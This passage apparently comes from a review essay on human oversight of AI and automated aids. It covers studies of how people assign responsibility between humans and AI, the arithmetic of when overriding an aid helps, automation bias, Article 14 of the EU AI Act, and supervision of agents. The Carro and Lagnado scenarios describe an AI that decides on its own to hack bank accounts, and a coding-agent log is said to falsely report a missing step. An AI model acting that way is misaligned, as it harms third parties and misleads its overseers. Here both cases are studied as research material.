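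- **Mind perception.** In study 4, participants thought an AI less able than a human to tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and plan. These ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people hold the employee responsible because they see the AI's role as constrained, not because they think it lacks a mind. This is plausible, but their tests favoured the autonomy explanation. Participants rated autonomy on the same kind of two-ended slider as responsibility, which alone can make the two ratings agree. They rated mind on a seven-point scale, and only for the teammate. No study compared the two explanations directly, and participants rated autonomy and mind after assigning responsibility.

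The name of the effect, "AI-induced human responsibility", may also be inaccurate, because the slider gives the employee every point that the AI does not receive. The employee's share would rise even if participants held the employee exactly as responsible as before and only held an AI less responsible than a colleague. Participants also could not assign any responsibility to the bank's managers or the AI's developer.

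Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the right answer, since the scenario gave no reason to suspect either member. This is reasonable for causal responsibility but not for role responsibility, because a bank can assign duties to an employee and hold the employee to account, but can't do the same with software. A participant who gave the employee 65 may have been judging role responsibility, and judging it correctly.

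### Who decides to do the harm

Loan scenarios don't specify what caused the mistake. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told readers who had done what. In their basic story, a user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions.

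Carro and Lagnado ran five online studies, the first with 50 participants and the others with about 160 each. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the loss, was to blame for it and could have foreseen it. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution. Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided in the second study and swapped the roles of human and AI in the third.

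| Scenario | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

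Most of the blame moved from the human to the AI once the AI chose the illegal means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Blame therefore depended on who had decided to commit the crime, and did not rise steadily with the AI's freedom of action.

The second study cannot separate the effect of the AI's freedom from the effect of the user's intentions. The user who orders the hack is a criminal described in the text as "malicious", while the other user makes a vague request for money. Readers could have blamed the user who asked for money less for that reason alone.

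Swapping the roles allows a more direct comparison, because a human and an AI then do the same thing. For carrying out a hack on another's orders, a human received 87 points of blame and an AI received 47 (d = 1.51). For ordering the hack, a human received 87 and an AI 57 (d = 0.99). For deciding to hack after a vague request, a human received 94 and an AI 74. People therefore blamed a human more than an AI for the same contribution, even though they blamed the AI more than the user in the basic story.

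Carro and Lagnado attribute this to perceived autonomy. A human who receives a criminal order can refuse it, so carrying it out suggests that the human shares the intention. Readers may assume that an AI cannot refuse.

Participants also distinguished causation from blame. They rated an AI that carried out an order 15 points higher for causing the loss than for being to blame for it. Their ratings of causation did not depend only on whether the loss would have happened without the human or the AI (the but-for test). When the human ordered the hack, participants thought the loss was about equally unlikely without either one, but they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause.

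The fourth study added a developer to the story. In the version where the user ordered the hack, the developer had released the AI despite knowing from tests that it could help attack banks. The developer received 78 for both causation and blame. In the version where the AI decided to hack, the developer had failed to test it properly. Adding the developer to this version lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 38, although the user now also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. The AI's rating changed little.

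In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had decided to hack, the user's causal rating was 25, half the rating with an undivided AI. A company's description of its system could therefore affect how people judge the user. But some of the difference may come from the participants, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups for separate studies rather than assigning people at random. The same applies to the effects of swapping the roles and adding the developer, because both come from comparisons with the second study, whose participants were seven to nine years younger on average.

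### Why the answers point in different directions

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people shift responsibility towards the human. The basic bank story seems to show the opposite, but the two results are compatible. In the loan scenarios nobody knows who made the mistake, so readers rely on assumptions about who is normally in charge, whereas readers of the bank story know that the AI chose the crime. Both papers find that when a human and an AI make the same contribution, people assign more responsibility to the human.

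The lower control people felt with Bobby is also consistent with the loan studies, because the comparisons differ. Le and colleagues compared working with an artificial partner to working alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared it to working with a human colleague. People might feel most responsible alone, less so with an AI and least with another person. None of the four papers tested all three arrangements.

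In the fourth loan study, participants gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave another employee in the same position. Although this self-protection lowered the ratings, an AI teammate still raised the human share by about 10 points when participants judged themselves and 9 when they judged the other employee.

The difference between a real task and a written scenario could matter more. Someone overseeing the drone experiences the greyed-out buttons and the time limit, and knows what they were trying to do. A reader of the loan scenario has to imagine these details, and may picture an employee who could easily have checked the AI's work. If the AI had allowed that employee only one button, readers might have moved the slider towards the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when procedures constrain the human.

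Perceived freedom to choose would explain much of the pattern. People with only one available action felt less responsible, an employee who seemed freer than the AI received more of the responsibility, and an AI that chose to commit a crime received more blame than one that obeyed an order. Perceived freedom explains the results with Bobby less well, because those participants kept the same options and still felt less control.

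### What the ratings can be compared with

The ratings in these four papers have no common unit, although most run from 0 or 1 to 100. A rating is therefore most informative when researchers compare it with another answer to the same question in the same study.

| Scale | Suitable comparison | Unsuitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement from 1 to 7 that a party was responsible (Faas and colleagues) | Groups with different numbers of options after the same crash | A percentage share of the responsibility, or a rating of blame |
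| One slider from 0 to 100 between two teammates (Nyilasy and colleagues) | The same employee with a human or an AI teammate | The total responsibility of the team, or of anyone outside it |
| Separate ratings from 0 to 100 for each party (Carro and Lagnado) | A human and an AI in the same role, or causation and blame for one party | Shares that have to add up to 100 |
| Felt control from 1 to 100 (Le and colleagues) | The same person alone and with a partner | Blame, or how much the person actually contributed |
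| Ratio of reproduced to actual time (Le and colleagues) | The same person in another condition with the same intervals | Any rating of responsibility |

Converting ratings from one scale to another can make studies appear to contradict each other when they don't. In the bank story where the AI decides to hack, participants rated the human and the AI separately, giving the human 50 points of blame and the AI 74. They could have given both 100, as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also allows. Converted to shares of their sum, the ratings become 40% for the human and 60% for the AI, which seems to conflict with the 65 that an employee with an AI teammate received in the loan studies. But nobody knows how participants would have divided the blame for the hack on a single slider.

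These ratings also cannot be compared directly with a ResQu value. An overseer who always presses the only available button has a ResQu value of zero, but the overseer's rating concerns one crash and may also reflect a duty to watch the drone.

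## When overriding an automated recommendation helps or harms

Whether overriding an automated system helps depends on how often the system is wrong, how well the reviewer recognises its errors, and how serious each kind of mistake is. Neither a responsibility rating nor a ResQu value measures whether the reviewer was right to overrule the system.

### The override threshold

Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 95 cases out of 100. A reviewer judges whether each answer is correct and is right 70% of the time, both when the aid is right and when it is wrong. If the reviewer reverses every answer that seems wrong, they fix 70% of the aid's 5 errors, or 3.5, and spoil 30% of its 95 correct answers, or 28.5. Accuracy falls from 95% to 70%.

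Accuracy falls to exactly 70% because a reviewer who overrides the aid whenever they suspect it is wrong gets a yes-or-no question right only when their own judgment is right. The aid's better record then has no effect on the result.

To decide about a single answer, the reviewer needs the odds that it is wrong, given the evidence:

odds that the aid is wrong = [(1 − a) / a] × L,

where a is the aid's accuracy and L is how many times more common the reviewer's evidence is among wrong answers than among correct ones. Overriding is the better choice if these odds are greater than the cost of spoiling a correct answer divided by the cost of missing an error. In the example, the odds are 5/95 × 70/30, or about 0.12. An answer that the reviewer suspects is therefore still correct 89% of the time, and overriding it pays only if a missed error costs more than about eight times as much as a spoiled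 decision.

When one kind of error is much worse than the other, a reviewer may be right to override one of the aid's answers but not the other. Suppose the aid reads scans, its "tumour" and "no tumour" answers are equally reliable, and missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that when the reviewer suspects an answer, the odds that it is wrong are about one to eight. The reviewer should then reverse a suspicious "no tumour", because that requires odds of only more than one to ten. Reversing a suspicious "tumour" would require odds of more than ten to one, because it risks a missed tumour to avoid a false alarm. A hospital could also let an override trigger a second opinion instead of reversing the answer. A mistaken override would then waste only the time of another reading, so much lower odds of error would justify an override.

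With an aid that is right only 70% of the time, the same reviewer fixes 21 errors and spoils 21 correct answers per 100. Accuracy stays at 70%, even though the reviewer has reversed 42 answers. With this aid, overriding every suspected error reduces overall harm if a missed error does even slightly more harm than a spoiled correct answer.

The reviewer can do better by acting only on strong suspicions. If their suspicions vary in strength as signal detection theory assumes, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer does best with the 70% aid by reversing about 18 answers in 100, which raises accuracy to 75%. With the 95% aid, a reversal is justified only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a correct one. The reviewer would have evidence that strong in only about one case in 1,000.

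### When the reviewer knows something the aid does not

Suppose an aid reads scans with 95% accuracy but has no record of some patients' old operations, which can make a scan misleading. The doctor sometimes learns of such an operation from the patient. This happens in 40% of the cases the aid gets wrong and 1% of the cases it gets right. If the doctor overrides the aid only in these cases, then in every 100 cases the doctor corrects 2 errors and introduces about 1, so accuracy rises to about 96%.

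The doctor catches fewer errors than the reviewer who acts on every suspicion, but improves the result because the information rarely gives reason to doubt a correct answer. The table compares these policies by how many errors each fixes and how many correct answers each makes wrong per 100 cases.

| Aid's accuracy | Answers the reviewer reverses | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
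|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | All that seem wrong | 3.5 | 28.5 | 70% |
| 95% | Only those more likely wrong than right | 0.06 | 0.04 | 95% |
| 95% | Only those that outside information contradicts | 2 | 1 | 96% |
| 70% | All that seem wrong | 21 | 21 | 70% |
| 70% | Only those more likely wrong than right | 11.7 | 6.4 | 75% |

A reviewer who sees only the information the aid used is less able to catch its errors, because the two will tend to be wrong on the same cases. For example, an aid may be right in 95% of cases, while its reviewer recognises only half of its errors and doubts 30% of its correct answers. Overriding the aid on every suspicion then helps overall only if missing an error does more than 11 times as much harm as overturning a correct answer.

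### Why the override rate is not enough

Organisations can easily count overrides, but the count does not show whether the overrides helped. Suppose three reviewers work with the 95% aid. The first overrides it in 5 of 100 cases and is right in 4 of them. The second also overrides it in 5 cases, chosen at random. The third is the reviewer from the first example, who acts on every suspicion.

| | Selective reviewer | Random reviewer | Reviewer who acts on every suspicion |
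|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 100 cases | 5 | 5 | 32 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 80% | 5% | 11% |
| Share of the aid's errors caught | 80% | 5% | 70% |
| Final accuracy (aid alone: 95%) | 98% | 90.5% | 70% |

The first two reviewers override the aid exactly as often as it is wrong, but one improves the results and the other makes them worse. The random reviewer changes correct answers to wrong ones and leaves nearly all the aid's errors in place. An auditor who saw only the override rate could miss both problems and might even find the rate reassuring.

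A low share of correct overrides suggests that the reviewer intervenes too often. If wrong overrides and missed errors are equally harmful, the share should be above 50%. If a missed error is eight times as harmful as a wrong override, about 11% is enough. The share of errors caught shows how much the reviewer misses. Either figure alone can mislead, since a reviewer who overrides once a year and happens to be right scores 100% on the first, and one who overrides everything scores 100% on the second.

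An organisation therefore also needs to compare the joint result with what the aid and the person would each achieve alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. The overseer may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or rely on it so well that the pair outperforms both the person and the system. The paper explicitly includes reducing the risks that human intervention introduces only in the third.

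When some mistakes do more harm than others, accuracy is too crude a measure of how well a person and an automated system perform together. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, compared drivers' responses to an automated car's suggestions with the best possible responses. They asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from each combination of suggestion and response, and weighted the ratings by how accurate the car was. In a driving simulator, drivers with more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best score. Those with less time tended to choose the cautious action, such as avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested.

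All these measures require knowing which answers were correct, and an override can make this impossible. If a bank employee rejects an applicant whom the aid had approved, nobody will learn whether that applicant would have repaid the loan. An employer can avoid this problem by occasionally giving reviewers past cases with known outcomes.

### When following a wrong recommendation is a bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias. It is weak when people do not consult readily accessible evidence against the system's output, and strong when they know of such evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper does not count errors as automation bias when people's workload left them no reasonable chance to check.

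In a 1992 flight-simulator study, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots during an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist.

Unlike the definition given for the factory inspector, these two definitions do not require the contrary evidence to be strong enough to justify an override. Taken literally, they would count the reviewer in the first example as strongly biased for keeping an answer that seems wrong, even though the aid would be right 89% of the time. However, Jovchevski and colleagues describe the bias as *unwarranted* trust, which suggests they would not count this case as bias. To measure automation bias, a researcher therefore has to know both what evidence the reviewer had and which answers were wrong.

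### Teachers who left an AI's harsh grade in place

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which teachers had very strong evidence that a proposed grade was wrong. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others read that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

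The table shows the average distance between the teachers' grades and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Proposed grade | From a colleague | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The main finding is that the distance for harsh grades was 22% larger with the AI label. This estimate of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the label had no significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30 points. However, a model that combined both kinds of error showed a significant difference between them.

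The AI label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. Even when the grade came from a colleague, they removed little more than half of a 3-point mistake that they could have found by counting ticks. They did worse with lenient grades than with harsh ones, whoever had proposed them. Most of the error therefore seems to come from people staying close to a number they have already seen, and the AI label makes this somewhat worse for harsh grades.

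Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI system seems competent. In their analysis, the AI's perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect and its perceived responsibility for 47%, which overlap because they add up to more than 100%. The teachers answered these questions after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had done. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades.

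The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology. Comfort with technology therefore did not make teachers better overseers, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Training may not be enough to make people good overseers either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

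Every proposed grade in the Greek experiment was wrong, so any move towards the fair grade was an improvement, and a reviewer who distrusted everything the AI produced would have done well. The results show how far experts correct errors, but not how often they would wrongly change a correct grade.

### Professionals who ignored useful advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found the opposite problem. The participants were 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back.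 The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums correctly or repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems: a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality. The generic system correctly predicted whether an applicant would be among the top 30% about 91% of the time, and the fair one about 85%. Rejecting every applicant would have been right about 70% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues warn that the two systems' accuracy figures may be too high because they did not test the systems on separate data.

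Most participants would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time than they did with their own choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They earned no more with an AI than without one, and they were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

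The researchers gave the professionals and the AI the same facts about each applicant. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. That may be true when they meet applicants in person, but in the experiment they had no information that the AI lacked.

The professionals ignored most of the advice but still absorbed some of its bias. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans, but with the generic system they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers override a fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. In their data, however, these preferences influenced choices as much with either AI as without one, so being able to override did not make participants more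 biased.

These results also show that the costs in the override formula depend on whose interests count. Overriding the generic system was usually a mistake when judged by the participants' earnings. But an employer that always followed the system would be choosing men over women because of their gender, which is illegal. Overriding it to prevent that would be justified even if it lowered earnings. *Better together*, a legal analysis of the AI Act, describes correcting biased AI as one purpose of human oversight, but the overseers in this experiment did not achieve it.

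### Whether people ignore advice where it would help most

In *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Himmelreich argues that people should not oversee AI recommendations in some situations, because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones. They would then trust their own answer and follow the AI least when its advice would help most. This would be worse than a general reluctance to take advice, because reviewers would override the AI most in the cases where they are most often wrong.

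The closest support comes from experiments on delegation. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) had people either classify images themselves or hand them over to an AI that was better at the task on average. In the published version, they report that human and AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI chose which images to pass to the human. When the humans chose, the result was no better than the AI's. The humans were poor judges of their own ability and often misjudged how difficult the hard images were.

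This supports the first half of Himmelreich's argument, that people do not know which cases are hard for them. It is less direct evidence about overriding, because the participants decided whether to delegate and did not review an answer. A reviewer whose answer differs from the AI's has a warning that the case may be harder than it looks.

In *Guided By AI* (2024), by contrast, people exploring data used 57% of an AI's suggestions on a hard task and 50% on an easy one, although the AI was less accurate on the hard task. They also accepted irrelevant suggestions more often on the hard task, but both rates were low (3.0% and 1.5%). The two findings are compatible if people seek help when a task is obviously difficult and refuse it when the difficulty is hidden. Himmelreich's argument also assumes that the AI is better than the person on the hard cases, which is not always true.

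The more general claim that overconfidence makes people take too little advice has better support. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants who overestimated their own competence relied significantly less on an AI system than others. After a tutorial made them aware of their overestimation, they relied on the system more appropriately. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own evidence was. These results fit one explanation of the sorting experiment, that students took 46% of the responsibility instead of 12% because they were overconfident.

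Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. A reviewer can therefore check a prediction less carefully because the AI is confident, and still give it too little weight.

### The case for mandatory review

The main argument for human review is that technical safeguards leave some risks in place. Gaube and colleagues point out that a model can perform worse over time, be manipulated by attackers, and produce unfair results even when it works as designed. A model that was 95% accurate on past cases could fall to 60% on new ones. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time would then be the better judge, but an organisation that had abolished review would have no one to notice the drop.

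Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people in high-stakes work have a moral duty to exercise their own judgment, and that deferring to a system despite contrary evidence compromises both this duty and their autonomy. They want interfaces to slow users down with questions and counter-evidence. This should help when reviewers overlook good evidence, as the teachers did. But reviewers who already act on too many weak suspicions may not benefit from being given more.

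Even supporters of human review think it works only under certain conditions. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. The position paper *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls oversight a necessary safeguard but warns that without explicit conditions it may be an illusion of control. The reviewer in the first example could meet all four conditions to some degree and still lower accuracy by 25 points, because they have enough facts to raise suspicions but not enough to settle them.

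### The case for binding oneself to defer

Himmelreich proposes that people who know they judge difficulty badly should commit in advance to following the AI. They need to do this beforehand because they won't recognize a hard case that looks easy when it comes up. The reviewer who is right 70% of the time would gain 25 percentage points of accuracy by committing to follow the aid that is right 95% of the time, instead of acting on every suspicion.

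Such a commitment need not violate the duty to exercise judgment, since choosing a policy on good evidence is itself an exercise of judgment. Himmelreich also argues that third parties may commit decision-makers who do not commit themselves. This is harder to defend, because the decision-maker no longer makes the choice. An employer that requires staff to follow every recommendation and still names them as the responsible decision-makers turns them into moral crumple zones.

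The commitment also has a drawback when the reviewer has good outside information. The doctor who knows about the operation would lose the extra point of accuracy. A better rule would be to follow the aid unless certain facts are present, and to list those facts in advance, using cases where they predicted errors. Reviewers could not then override the aid just because they felt sure they were right.

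The AI can also decide which cases a person sees, as in the successful version of the delegation experiment. Suppose that, out of every 100 cases, the 95% accurate aid gets an average of 89.5 right in one group of 90 and only 5.5 right in the other 10. If it passes those 10 to a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 96.5%. The gain disappears if the reviewer also finds those 10 cases hard and gets only 55% of them right.

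The AI's expressed confidence would also have to match its accuracy. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence. The misuse rate, a measure of over-reliance, was 41% in this group, compared with 28% among participants whose AI expressed suitable confidence.

The choice between review and deference depends mostly on whether reviewers can tell their good overrides from their bad ones, which an organisation can test. If most of a reviewer's overrides are wrong, and missing one of the aid's errors is no worse than overriding a correct answer, deferring is better. Someone should still monitor the aid's accuracy over many cases, which Gaube and colleagues treat as a separate, systemic layer of oversight. Checking a sample of answers against known outcomes would reveal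 a fall in accuracy from 95% to 60% much more reliably than one person's suspicions about individual answers.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and grading students, so the article could apply to systems like those in the two experiments. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the weapon in the earlier example.

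The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, and does not require anyone to check whether overrides were correct.

Some of its duties could still reduce needless overrides indirectly. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly, so if it is right 95% of the time, they should know that. But the override threshold also depends on how good the reviewer is. Another article requires organisations that use a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but not to test whether those people improve the results.

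One could also argue that needless overrides already breach the requirement of *effective* oversight. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer who overturns eight correct decisions for each error fixed will often increase both. The article's wording is compatible with this reading but does not make it explicit.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article forbids acting on a match, with some exceptions, until at least two people have separately confirmed it, so a single reviewer's doubt is enough to block it. This asymmetry makes sense if wrongly detaining someone is much worse than missing a match. In hiring and lending, where both kinds of mistake harm an applicant or the organisation, reviewers need more guidance. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for it, and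 in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab recommends guidelines on when and how to override.

The oversight duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duty. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

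## Reviewing the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, so intervening in one also changes those that follow, whereas overriding a single recommendation settles only that case. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) gives an example from the log of a coding agent. The agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step. After the failed read, a supervisor could have let the agent continue, checked its later claims more carefully or taken over. A supervisor who took over would also have had to decide when to hand control back.

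Some oversight happens before the agent acts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. They found that developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the result.

### Checking, stopping and correcting too much

A reviewer can waste effort on an agent without changing anything it does. Excessive checking means looking at more actions than the expected benefit justifies. If one leaves aside the reviewer's false alarms, a check is worth making when

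p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss avoided by catching the mistake now instead of later, and c the cost of the check. Suppose 1% of actions are wrong, the reviewer notices 70% of mistakes and a check takes one minute. If a mistake would take three hours to repair later, each check saves 1.26 minutes on average, slightly more than it costs. If the repair would take half an hour, each check saves about 13 seconds and is not worth making.

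Excessive stopping means halting an agent that should have continued. The override threshold for a single decision applies at every step, but the chance of at least one mistaken stop grows with the length of the task. A reviewer who stops 5% of correct actions will interrupt 64% of 20-step runs in which every action is correct.

A reviewer's correction is harmful if it leads to a worse result than the agent's original action would have. Whether it does depends on who acts next. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse arrangement, in which an AI system corrects people playing chess. The strongest move can be bad advice because it may work only if the player finds the right moves afterwards. If the system can intervene only once, its best correction is the move with the highest expected value given how that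 player will continue.

The same reasoning applies when a person corrects an agent. Suppose the agent's design for a program will work 80% of the time if the agent builds it. The reviewer prefers another design, which will work 95% of the time if the reviewer builds it but only 60% if the agent does. Imposing the new design and handing control back to the agent lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The reviewer can raise it by 15 points by taking over the work, but that takes more of the reviewer's time.

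Researchers can measure interventions in more detail when people review an agent's actions than when they review a single recommendation. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) records how often users step in, how many steps they take per agent step, and how often the agent gets control back. These figures distinguish a brief correction from a takeover but, like an override rate, do not show whether the intervention helped.

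### Too many interventions by a program

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that compares people's interventions in an AI agent's work with the best possible interventions, or that calculates a responsibility measure for them. Meyer's closest recent work, *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer), still concerns an aid rather than an agent. It adapts a model of the human contribution to account for the context in which people use automation, and compares the model with the behaviour of 400 participants in an aided signal detection task.

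The most direct evidence that frequent intervention can harm an agent's performance comes from *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which tested an automated controller that could step in while an agent was using software tools. With no rule for when to leave the agent alone, the controller's intervention rate was 93%, and the agent's overall score was 0.071 lower than without the controller (standard error 0.015). With such a rule, the rate fell to 23%, and the score was 0.034 higher than without the controller.

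Across nine decision rules, more frequent intervention was associated with worse performance (a correlation of −0.77). The paper warns that frequency may not be the only reason. It also leaves open whether the controller's choice of action works any better than a fixed action taken about as often. Still, the result shows that a controller that chooses well on recorded cases can make a working agent perform worse by intervening too often. This may not apply to people, who get tired, spend time on each intervention and may know things that the agent does not.

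### Customer service at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of people supervising an AI agent. The experiment took place in August 2024 on Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, and covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an agent that handled standard enquiries, while they continued to handle all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers handled every chat without the agent.

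On the standard enquiries, the agent and its supervisors finished 16.8% faster than workers without the agent, but customers' ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem within seven days. Ratings for the supervisors' other chats were 0.09 points higher, apparently because the supervisors could give them more attention. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster and its quality did not change significantly.

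A person took over in 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent began. In most of these cases, a monitoring algorithm had called the supervisor, either because the enquiry was beyond the agent's abilities or because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. In others, the supervisor stepped in before the algorithm raised an alarm. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of chat with similar ones that control workers had handled from start to finish.

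| Reason for the takeover | Chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Algorithm found an upset customer | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |

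The supervisors restored the usual quality of service after a technical failure, though it took longer. They did much worse with customers who were already upset. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing. Alarms about upset customers tended to come late in the chat, after frustration had built up, whereas technical alarms and the supervisors' own interventions came much earlier.

The supervisors also made less effort after an alarm about an upset customer. They replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, although they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the supervisors thought these chats could not be repaired. When supervisors stepped in on their own initiative, they worked about as hard as after a technical alarm. These chats seem to have included both technical and emotional problems, which supports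 the explanation based on timing.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the agent's overall effect, because Alibaba randomised the workers but not the takeovers. Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but the customers in one group had become upset and most of those in the other probably had not. Some of the 0.93-point drop may therefore be due to more difficult customers rather than late intervention. Sending some alarms earlier at random would separate the two effects.

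The experiment also cannot show whether the supervisors intervened too often. Testing that would require letting the agent continue in some of the chats that a person would have taken over, and comparing the results. The 65% takeover rate is for an agent that Alibaba developed in May 2024, so it is a poor guide to how much help a current agent needs.

### Robots that get stuck

Studies of robots come closer to an optimal benchmark. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. In each of four scenarios, the robot eventually got stuck at a place the researchers had chosen. Participants could intervene once, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers compared the time of the intervention with a baseline of ten seconds after the robot got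 stuck.

The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced ones, whose timing was closer to the baseline. Novices reacted to clear signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the others knew the robot better and gave it more time to free itself.

Novices appear to have stopped the robot too readily, but the study cannot establish this. The baseline is the point when the failure had become obvious, not when help would have been most useful. The robot also failed in every scenario, so leaving it alone was never the right choice. The published statistics imply that the analysis treated each person's four interventions as independent, which makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

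The best evidence on the quality of supervisors' corrections comes from *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), which recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three object-handling tasks. The supervisors were in control for about a fifth of the recorded steps. For each task, the researchers had trained a reference policy, a program that estimates how promising each situation and each action is.

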